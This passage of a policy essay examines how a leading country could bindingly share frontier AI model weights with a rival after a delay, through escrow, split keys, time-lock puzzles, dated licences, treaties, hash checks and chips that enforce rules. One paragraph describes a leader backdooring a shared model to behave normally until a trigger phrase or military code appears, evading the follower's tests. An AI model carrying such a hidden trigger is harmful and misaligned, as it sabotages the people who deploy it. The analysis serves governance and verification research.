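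The length of a promise may matter more than how many were kept. Of the two dated pledges that companies kept, one ran for a week and the other for ten days, and each concerned a finished model that the company already wanted to publish. The one that failed ran for six months, during which SpaceX bought the company that made it. Under a 12-month lag, the leader would deliver each model at least a year after launching it, and an agreement lasting several years would have to hold through many changes like that purchase.

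The stakes were also very different from those of an agreement between governments. Musk asked for nothing in exchange for Grok 3, so withholding it lost him only some goodwill. In the leader's sharing condition ($v_n \ge g_n$), $v$ was close to zero, so even a small gain from withholding was enough reason to break the promise. Grok 3 had little value to rivals by February 2026, because open models then trailed the best closed ones by only about four months. A government receiving a rival's restraint in return would have a much better reason to keep its promise. xAI's failure is therefore weak evidence that a state would cheat, and the pledges that companies kept are equally weak evidence that it wouldn't, because publishing served the companies' interests at the time.

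The record is more directly relevant to whether a government could deliver the models it promised. If Washington had promised Beijing Grok 3 twelve months after launch, it would have had to get the weights from SpaceX in the same month that the company missed its own deadline. Musk's posts gave nobody a right to demand the weights, but a licence that becomes open on a set date might have.

Most of the companies that published their newest models were also behind at the time. xAI was well behind OpenAI when it opened Grok-1, and Moonshot was competing with American companies that had far more chips. OpenAI was ahead of its rivals when it published GPT-2, but it stopped publishing its flagships after that. Meta is an exception, since it kept Muse Spark closed even though it wasn't leading the field. Still, the country offering lagged sharing would be in the lead, and no company in the table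 has regularly published its old flagships while leading.

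## Ways to make delayed release binding

xAI broke its promise on Grok 3 by doing nothing when the date arrived. A binding arrangement reverses the default, so that the model comes out unless somebody acts to stop it. Lawyers and cryptographers already have several devices that could do this for a finished model.

### Escrow

In escrow, a third party holds something and must release it when a set condition is met. Software buyers have long used it to get a supplier's source code if the supplier goes bankrupt. Under lagged sharing, the leader would deposit each model on the day of deployment, along with the software needed to run the weights and a record of test scores. Twelve months later, the third party would send the package to the follower without asking the leader.

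The leader could still stop a release by pressuring the custodian. In June 2026 a licence demand from the US Commerce Department made Anthropic switch off two models worldwide, and an American custodian would have to obey a similar order. A custodian in Switzerland wouldn't, but sending the weights there would be an export, so Washington could block each new deposit.

The custodian would also be an obvious target for thieves. If the leader deploys a model every four months and shares each one 12 months later, the custodian always holds about three models that the rival hasn't yet received, including the newest. The leader would have to trust the custodian's staff, security and host government with those models.

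### Split keys

Encryption removes most of that risk. The leader can encrypt the weights with a key a few dozen characters long and guard only the key. The encrypted file can be stored anywhere, even on the follower's own servers, where the leader can't take it back.

The leader can then divide the key so that no single holder can use it. In the standard method, invented by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, the leader can let any two holders rebuild the key by choosing a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the key and giving each holder a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two holders can combine their points to find the line and the key, but one holder alone learns nothing about the key, because a line can be drawn from a single point to any possible key. Requiring three holders takes a parabola, and higher thresholds use more complicated curves.

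Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, point out that a threshold protects against two opposite failures. Some holders might sell their shares early, and others might die or disappear. The table assumes that each holder has a 5 percent chance of leaking its share and a 10 percent chance of losing it or refusing to hand it over, independently of the others. (Both figures are invented.)

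| Arrangement | Chance that the model opens early | Chance that it never opens |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian | 5% | 10% |
| Any 2 of 5 holders | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| Any 3 of 5 holders | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Any 4 of 5 holders | 0.003% | 8.1% |

With $d$ holders and a threshold of $k$, it takes $k$ of them to open the model early and $d - k + 1$ to block its release. These two numbers add up to $d + 1$, so raising $k$ makes it harder to open the model early but easier to block its release.

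It is optimistic to assume that the holders would act independently. If three of the five were governments that depend on American military protection, Washington might be able to block a three-of-five release with little effort. The two sides would probably spend longer negotiating the list of holders than the cryptography.

### Time-lock encryption

Rivest and colleagues also described a method that needs no key holders. The leader locks the key inside a calculation that takes a known amount of time, and the follower gets the key by finishing the calculation.

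The leader picks two large secret prime numbers, $p$ and $q$, and publishes their product $n$. It also publishes a starting number $a$ and a number of steps $t$. The solver has to find

$$b = a^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

which it does by squaring $a$, keeping the remainder after division by $n$, squaring that, and so on $t$ times. Each step needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers are no quicker than one. The leader has a shortcut because it knows $p$ and $q$. It can replace the enormous exponent $2^t$ with its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$ and calculate $b$ almost at once. It then uses $b$ to mask the key to the weights, publishes the result and destroys $p$ and $q$. From then on nobody can stop the release, including the leader.

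To make a puzzle last $T$ seconds, the leader gives it $t = TS$ squarings, where $S$ is the number of squarings the solver's computer can do per second. But the leader has to guess $S$.

#### A 35-year puzzle that lasted 20

Rivest made such a guess in 1999, for a time capsule that MIT meant to keep shut for 35 years. According to a transcript of his talk *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, he started from 3,000 squarings a second and assumed that computers would get 22 percent faster each year until 2012 and 7.5 percent faster each year after that. He therefore required about 80 trillion squarings, roughly 850 years of work at the 1999 speed.

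Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer, finished the calculation in April 2019 on an ordinary desktop processor (MIT CSAIL, *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*). It took him three years and three months, according to Rivest's slides, *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (2019). A second team needed only two months, using chips that can be reconfigured for a single task.

Those times work out to about 780,000 squarings a second for Fabrot's desktop computer and 15 million for the second team's special chips. Rivest's assumptions gave about 65,000 for 2019, so the desktop computer was about 12 times as fast as he had expected, and the chips were more than 200 times as fast.

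Suppose a leader in 2019 had wanted to lock a model for 12 months. A puzzle that took Fabrot's computer 12 months would have taken the team with special chips less than three weeks, and one that took those chips 12 months would have taken Fabrot's computer nearly 20 years. To set the right difficulty, the leader would have needed to know how fast a machine its rival could build in secret.

Steady progress in hardware also moves the date, because a solver can carry its latest result over to a faster machine. If speeds rise by a fraction $r$ each year, a puzzle set for $T$ years at today's speed opens after

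$$\frac{\ln\left(1 + T\ln(1+r)\right)}{\ln(1+r)}$$

years. At 22 percent a year, a 12-month puzzle opens after about 10.9 months and a five-year puzzle after about 3.5 years. For the lags that matter here, ordinary progress costs the leader a few weeks, but a surprise like the special chips could cost it nearly the whole lag.

A time-lock puzzle also doesn't open by itself. Someone has to run a computer on it without a break, and the delay begins only when they start. Rivest and colleagues thought puzzles best suited to delays of under a month for this reason, though a government waiting for a frontier model would readily set aside a few machines.

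#### Better clocks

Sayadi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles*, call the older designs "step-lock" puzzles because they fix the number of steps, not the time. Their alternative ties the puzzle to one chip. Tiny manufacturing flaws make every such chip answer questions in its own way, and each answer takes a fixed time. The puzzle-maker asks the chip one random question and uses the answer to lock the key. The solver must try the possible questions one by one on the same chip, and no other computer can help.

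This suits a targeted transfer, because the leader could give the chip to the follower along with the encrypted model. But the follower's engineers would then have the chip, and if they learned to predict its answers, they could solve the puzzle in software. Sayadi and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to make such chips immune to machine-learning attacks, and that their prototype tests only the timing and error correction.

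A network of key holders can time a release much more accurately. drand's *Timelock Encryption* describes a public service run by the League of Entropy, a group that began this version of its network with 18 organisations running 22 computers. The computers jointly sign a numbered message at regular intervals, and each number corresponds to a known time. *tlock* (2023) explains that each signature also works as a decryption key. Anyone can lock a file today so that only the signature for a chosen future time will open it.

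The same signature opens every file locked to that moment, so members can't hold back one AI model without breaking the service for all its other users. That makes political pressure harder to apply. It also means that a leader who wants to share a model with only one recipient must add a second lock that needs that recipient's key.

drand can still fail if enough members collude, since they could work out all the future keys. If the group shut down, its members would delete their keys, and files locked to later dates would stay locked. The service was not built to hold the secrets of a superpower, and its members might leave if it were asked to.

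Both drand and Rivest's puzzles would fail against a large quantum computer. Nobody has one yet, but AI is making cryptography less predictable. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, reports that unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the NSA to urge an immediate move to quantum-resistant encryption. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, describes an attack that an Anthropic model found on the new quantum-resistant standards, but the attack would need far more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The risk seems small for a 12-month lag, but it grows if the leader locks models for five years and gives the follower the encrypted files at the start.

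### Licences and laws

Under the Business Source License, which the database company MariaDB created, a developer publishes its source code straight away but restricts commercial use. On a fixed change date, at most four years after publication, each version switches to an open-source licence that the developer named in advance. The developer has already granted these later rights, so it doesn't have to do anything on that date and can't withdraw them.

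A licence like this permits people to use a file but doesn't supply it. Software users have the code from the start, whereas nobody outside xAI had the weights of Grok 3. A dated licence would have helped only if xAI had published the weights under restrictions or left them with a custodian. It would then have protected companies that wanted to build on the model from lawsuits.

The change date also applies only to versions the developer has already published. When the software company HashiCorp moved its products from an open-source licence to the Business Source License in 2023, only earlier versions stayed open source.

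A law could reach furthest, because it can apply to models not yet trained and companies not yet founded. Congress could require every developer above a certain size to deposit its models and release them after 12 months. It could also approve the exports in advance, so that a custodian would not need a new licence for each model. But a law is also the easiest device for the leader to undo, because Congress could repeal it, a court could suspend it, or a president could decline to enforce it.

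A treaty adds a second government that can object, but treaties usually allow withdrawal. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice to withdraw. If a sharing treaty had the same clause and a 12-month lag, a leader that gave notice would never have to share any model it had deployed in the previous six months. A notice period equal to the lag would cover every model deployed up to the day of notice.

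### Checking that the sealed file is the real model

A follower that waits a year for a model needs to know that it will receive a working one. Encryption makes this harder to check because an encrypted file looks like random noise. Rivest and colleagues concede that under their scheme the hidden message "could be junk" even if the holders have genuine shares of a genuine key.

A published hash would let the follower check that the leader hadn't swapped the model file before releasing it. A hash is a short string that a standard calculation produces from a file of any size. Changing a single number in the file changes the hash, and nobody knows how to make a second file with the same hash. The leader would publish the hash on the day it deployed the model. When the model opened a year later, the follower would run the same calculation on the released file and compare the results. A match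 wouldn't prove that customers had ever used that model, because the leader could have published the hash of a worse one.

Supervised tests can link the hashed file to the model the leader deploys. On deployment day, inspectors from both sides could load the file onto a computer with no network connection and compute its hash themselves. They would then run questions chosen by the follower and compare the answers with those from the leader's public service, using accounts the leader couldn't identify. If a substitute model would give a recognisably different answer to one question in ten, the chance that it would match on 50 random questions is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5 percent.

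Models choose their words partly at random, so the inspectors would have to compare patterns of answers instead of exact text. A commercial service may also pass requests to several models, give them tools or update them every few weeks, so the two sides would have to agree on which version to compare.

The follower might also refuse to reveal its questions, and the leader might refuse to give outsiders access to the weights. Petrie and colleagues describe tests that would keep both secret by running the model and the questions inside protected hardware that releases only the score. Developers have already built prototypes with existing chips. But Ansari noted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) that this kind of protection did not yet cover work spread over many chips, which the largest models need.

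Even with a perfect test, the follower would still have to worry about sabotage. A leader could train a model to behave normally until it met a certain phrase or worked on a certain kind of military code, and the follower's test questions would probably not include the trigger. The hash and scores would still match, and the follower would install the flaw itself. A careful government might use the shared model for research but keep it out of its weapons and power grid.

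### Models that do not exist yet

All the cryptographic devices need a finished model file. A custodian can hold the December 2026 model, but this doesn't oblige the leader to deposit the December 2027 model. That is the more serious problem, because the follower mainly fears future models.

Escrow deposits still help, because they give the follower notice. Suppose the lag is 12 months, the follower makes no progress of its own, and the leader abandons the scheme on 1 January 2028. Without escrow, the follower's last delivery is a model from January 2027, and by January 2029 it is 24 months behind. With escrow, the models deployed during 2027 keep arriving throughout 2028, so in January 2029 the follower is still 12 months behind and has had a year to restart its own programme.

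The notice is always as long as the lag. A three-month lag would narrow today's gap but give only three months of warning, while a 12-month lag would give a year of warning but leave today's gap unchanged.

Escrow also requires the leader to decide on deployment day whether to share a model, before it knows how much the model will help. Otherwise, the leader would decide after using the model for a year, when it may already have an overwhelming advantage. The follower notices a missing deposit immediately if the model is on public sale, but not if the leader uses it only internally.

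### Chips that enforce sharing

Aarne and Petrie consider getting around this by building the rule into the chips. In their design, each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, that monitors everything going in and out. It could encrypt data, sign records of the chip's activity and block forbidden work. One possible rule would prevent the chips from deploying a new model until they have proof that particular other countries have received it. This rule would cover models that nobody has thought of yet, since it applies to anything run on the chips.

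Petrie and colleagues explain that a guarantee processor could encrypt a model so that only one other chip could read it, and log the transfer. That log could serve as proof that the model was sent.

Aarne and Petrie doubt that the rule would work without a trusted third party acting like an escrow provider. If the follower has to confirm that the model arrived, it can refuse to and freeze the leader's business. If it doesn't have to confirm, the leader can send a useless file. A lag makes a third party even more necessary, because somebody must hold the key during the twelve months before the follower may have the model. The chips would then check that the leader had deposited the model, instead of checking for delivery, and the escrow provider would handle the release.

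The chips would also have to detect when a model is new, because a leader could call each one an update to its predecessor, as it could under a one-generation lag. A rule might instead require a deposit whenever the computing power used on a model since the last deposit passed a limit. Guarantee processors could in principle count that computing power.

#### Who controls the rule

A leader could impose this rule on itself. Petrie and colleagues describe "binding commitments", in which an owner sets a rule on its chips that it can't remove for a fixed period, and others can check that the rule is there. Owners would renew each commitment well before it expired. If a leader committed its chips for two years at a time and renewed after one, the follower would see a missed renewal a year before the rule lapsed.

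A treaty could go further and let several governments set the rules jointly. Each version of the chips' software would need all their signatures and would expire after perhaps three months, so nobody could keep running old rules. But one government could then shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie would let some fraction of the governments extend the current version. If that fraction is large, a small group can still threaten to shut down everyone's chips. If it is small, a government might agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own datacentres.

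None of this covers chips outside the scheme. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement of any such agreement into controlling the chips already under supervision, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect finding hidden chips to fail first as the computing power needed for a violation falls. Satellites reliably spot datacentres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them but located the buildings for only about 15 percent of the total. A hidden site of a few thousand chips couldn't train the next frontier model, but it could run one for a company's researchers.

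#### Letting a rival run a model it cannot copy

The same hardware could also make the leader more willing to share. Petrie and colleagues propose giving other countries private and irrevocable use of a model. The leader would encrypt the model so that only particular chips in the follower's country could run it. It might share a much newer model this way than it would as an ordinary file.

The follower couldn't fine-tune the model or study its design, and it would need special chips, probably made by companies under American influence. Beijing's reaction to the H200 suggests that it would dislike depending on such chips. If the chips need regular software updates and the leader can refuse to sign them, it can switch the model off, which breaks the promise that it can't take the model back. To prevent this, the follower would have to insist on a right to extend its own chips' software.

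The leader would risk the theft of a model with every enclosure it sent abroad. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining a random one in a thousand finished devices. If somebody had tampered with 1,000 of them, the chance of catching at least one would be 63 percent. But they note that one compromised device might be enough to steal a model, and the chance of catching a single device is 0.1 percent.

Each side would also distrust the other's components. Aarne and Petrie propose several remedies, such as placing one side's enclosure inside the other's, or passing everything through two guarantee processors, one built by each side. The processors would lock the chip if their outputs differed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the companion study on engineering, keeps the processor and the enclosure separate partly so that different parties can make them.

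#### How far away the hardware is

Ansari rated 20 proposed mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Ansari put chips with guarantee processors on the third step, "requires R&D", meaning the idea is plausible but nobody has a working prototype. A system in which several governments must approve a training run cryptographically was rated speculative. Physical inspection is possible now.

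Ansari cites an estimate that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to become widespread. If the leading chipmakers began at the start of 2027, the chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that outperforms the best human researchers in 2027. If they are right, the chips would arrive several years after a follower most needs them, although AI engineers may speed up the work.

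Petrie and colleagues think that some version is feasible, and that early ones could rely on locks, seals, cameras and sensors that wipe the memory when somebody breaks in. Ansari likewise argues that the standard should be reliable evidence of tampering, as in nuclear inspections, rather than unbreakable hardware. That standard makes sense for a limit on training, because the other side can respond once it sees a violation. It protects a shared model much less, because the weights may already have been copied elsewhere by the time an inspector finds the broken seal.

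Until better hardware exists, the two sides could jointly guard a datacentre in a neutral country where the follower could run the leader's newer models. The follower would have to trust that nobody there was reading its questions.

### Emergency brakes

A release that nobody can stop will go ahead even when there is a good reason to stop it. Suppose testers discover, nine months after deployment, that a model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. If the leader has already published the model inside a time-lock puzzle, the leader can only warn people to prepare.

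An agreement could include an emergency brake, but the leader would be tempted to pull it without good reason, so each design trades some safety for some credibility:

| Brake | When it would work | What it does to the promise |
|---|---|---|
| The leader can cancel a release alone | Any danger the leader admits | Leaves almost nothing, since the leader can cancel the models that matter most |
| Both sides must agree to cancel | Dangers that threaten both equally | Barely weakens it |
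| A neutral panel can cancel by majority | Dangers the panel understands in time | Makes it as reliable as the panel |
| The leader can delay a release once, for three months | Dangers that defenders can fix quickly | Weakens it by a known amount |
| The leader can cancel only if it also stops using the model | Dangers serious enough to give up the model | Weakens it little while the model is the leader's best |

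A delay widens the capability gap more when progress is faster. If capability doubles every 5.5 months, a single three-month delay on top of a 12-month lag raises the capability ratio from 4.5 to 6.6. If the leader could renew the delay twice, for nine months in total, the ratio would reach 14. If capability doubles every two months, the single three-month delay would raise the ratio from 64 to 181. If progress speeds up after the two sides sign, a delay clause that looked modest could do as much damage as a broken promise.

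The rule for what happens when a panel's members disagree or don't answer matters a great deal, and followers would be wise to read it first. A delay that lapses unless the panel renews it protects the follower, because the leader has to persuade the panel again every few months. If the delay instead lasts until the panel lifts it, the leader has the advantage and only needs to keep the panel divided.

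If the leader must give up a model it reports as dangerous, it loses something by raising a false alarm. The rule fails when the leader has already moved on to a better model, as it usually will have after 12 months. Negotiators could extend the rule to the model's successors, on the grounds that they are probably at least as dangerous, but a leader might then hesitate to report a real danger.

When the danger comes mainly from criminals, as with the virus-making model, the leader could withhold the model from the public but still deliver it to the follower. With split keys, the leader could lock the public copy and the follower's copy separately and let a panel withhold only the public one. The follower would still have its reassurance, provided it could prevent the weights from leaking.

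A leader could combine a time-lock puzzle with a panel that can stop a dangerous release, for example by hiding half the key in the puzzle and giving the panel the other half. But any way to stop the release gives people back the control that the puzzle was meant to remove. Somebody could bribe or threaten the panel, or wait for its members to retire. The leader has to decide whether to include a panel before sealing the file, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.
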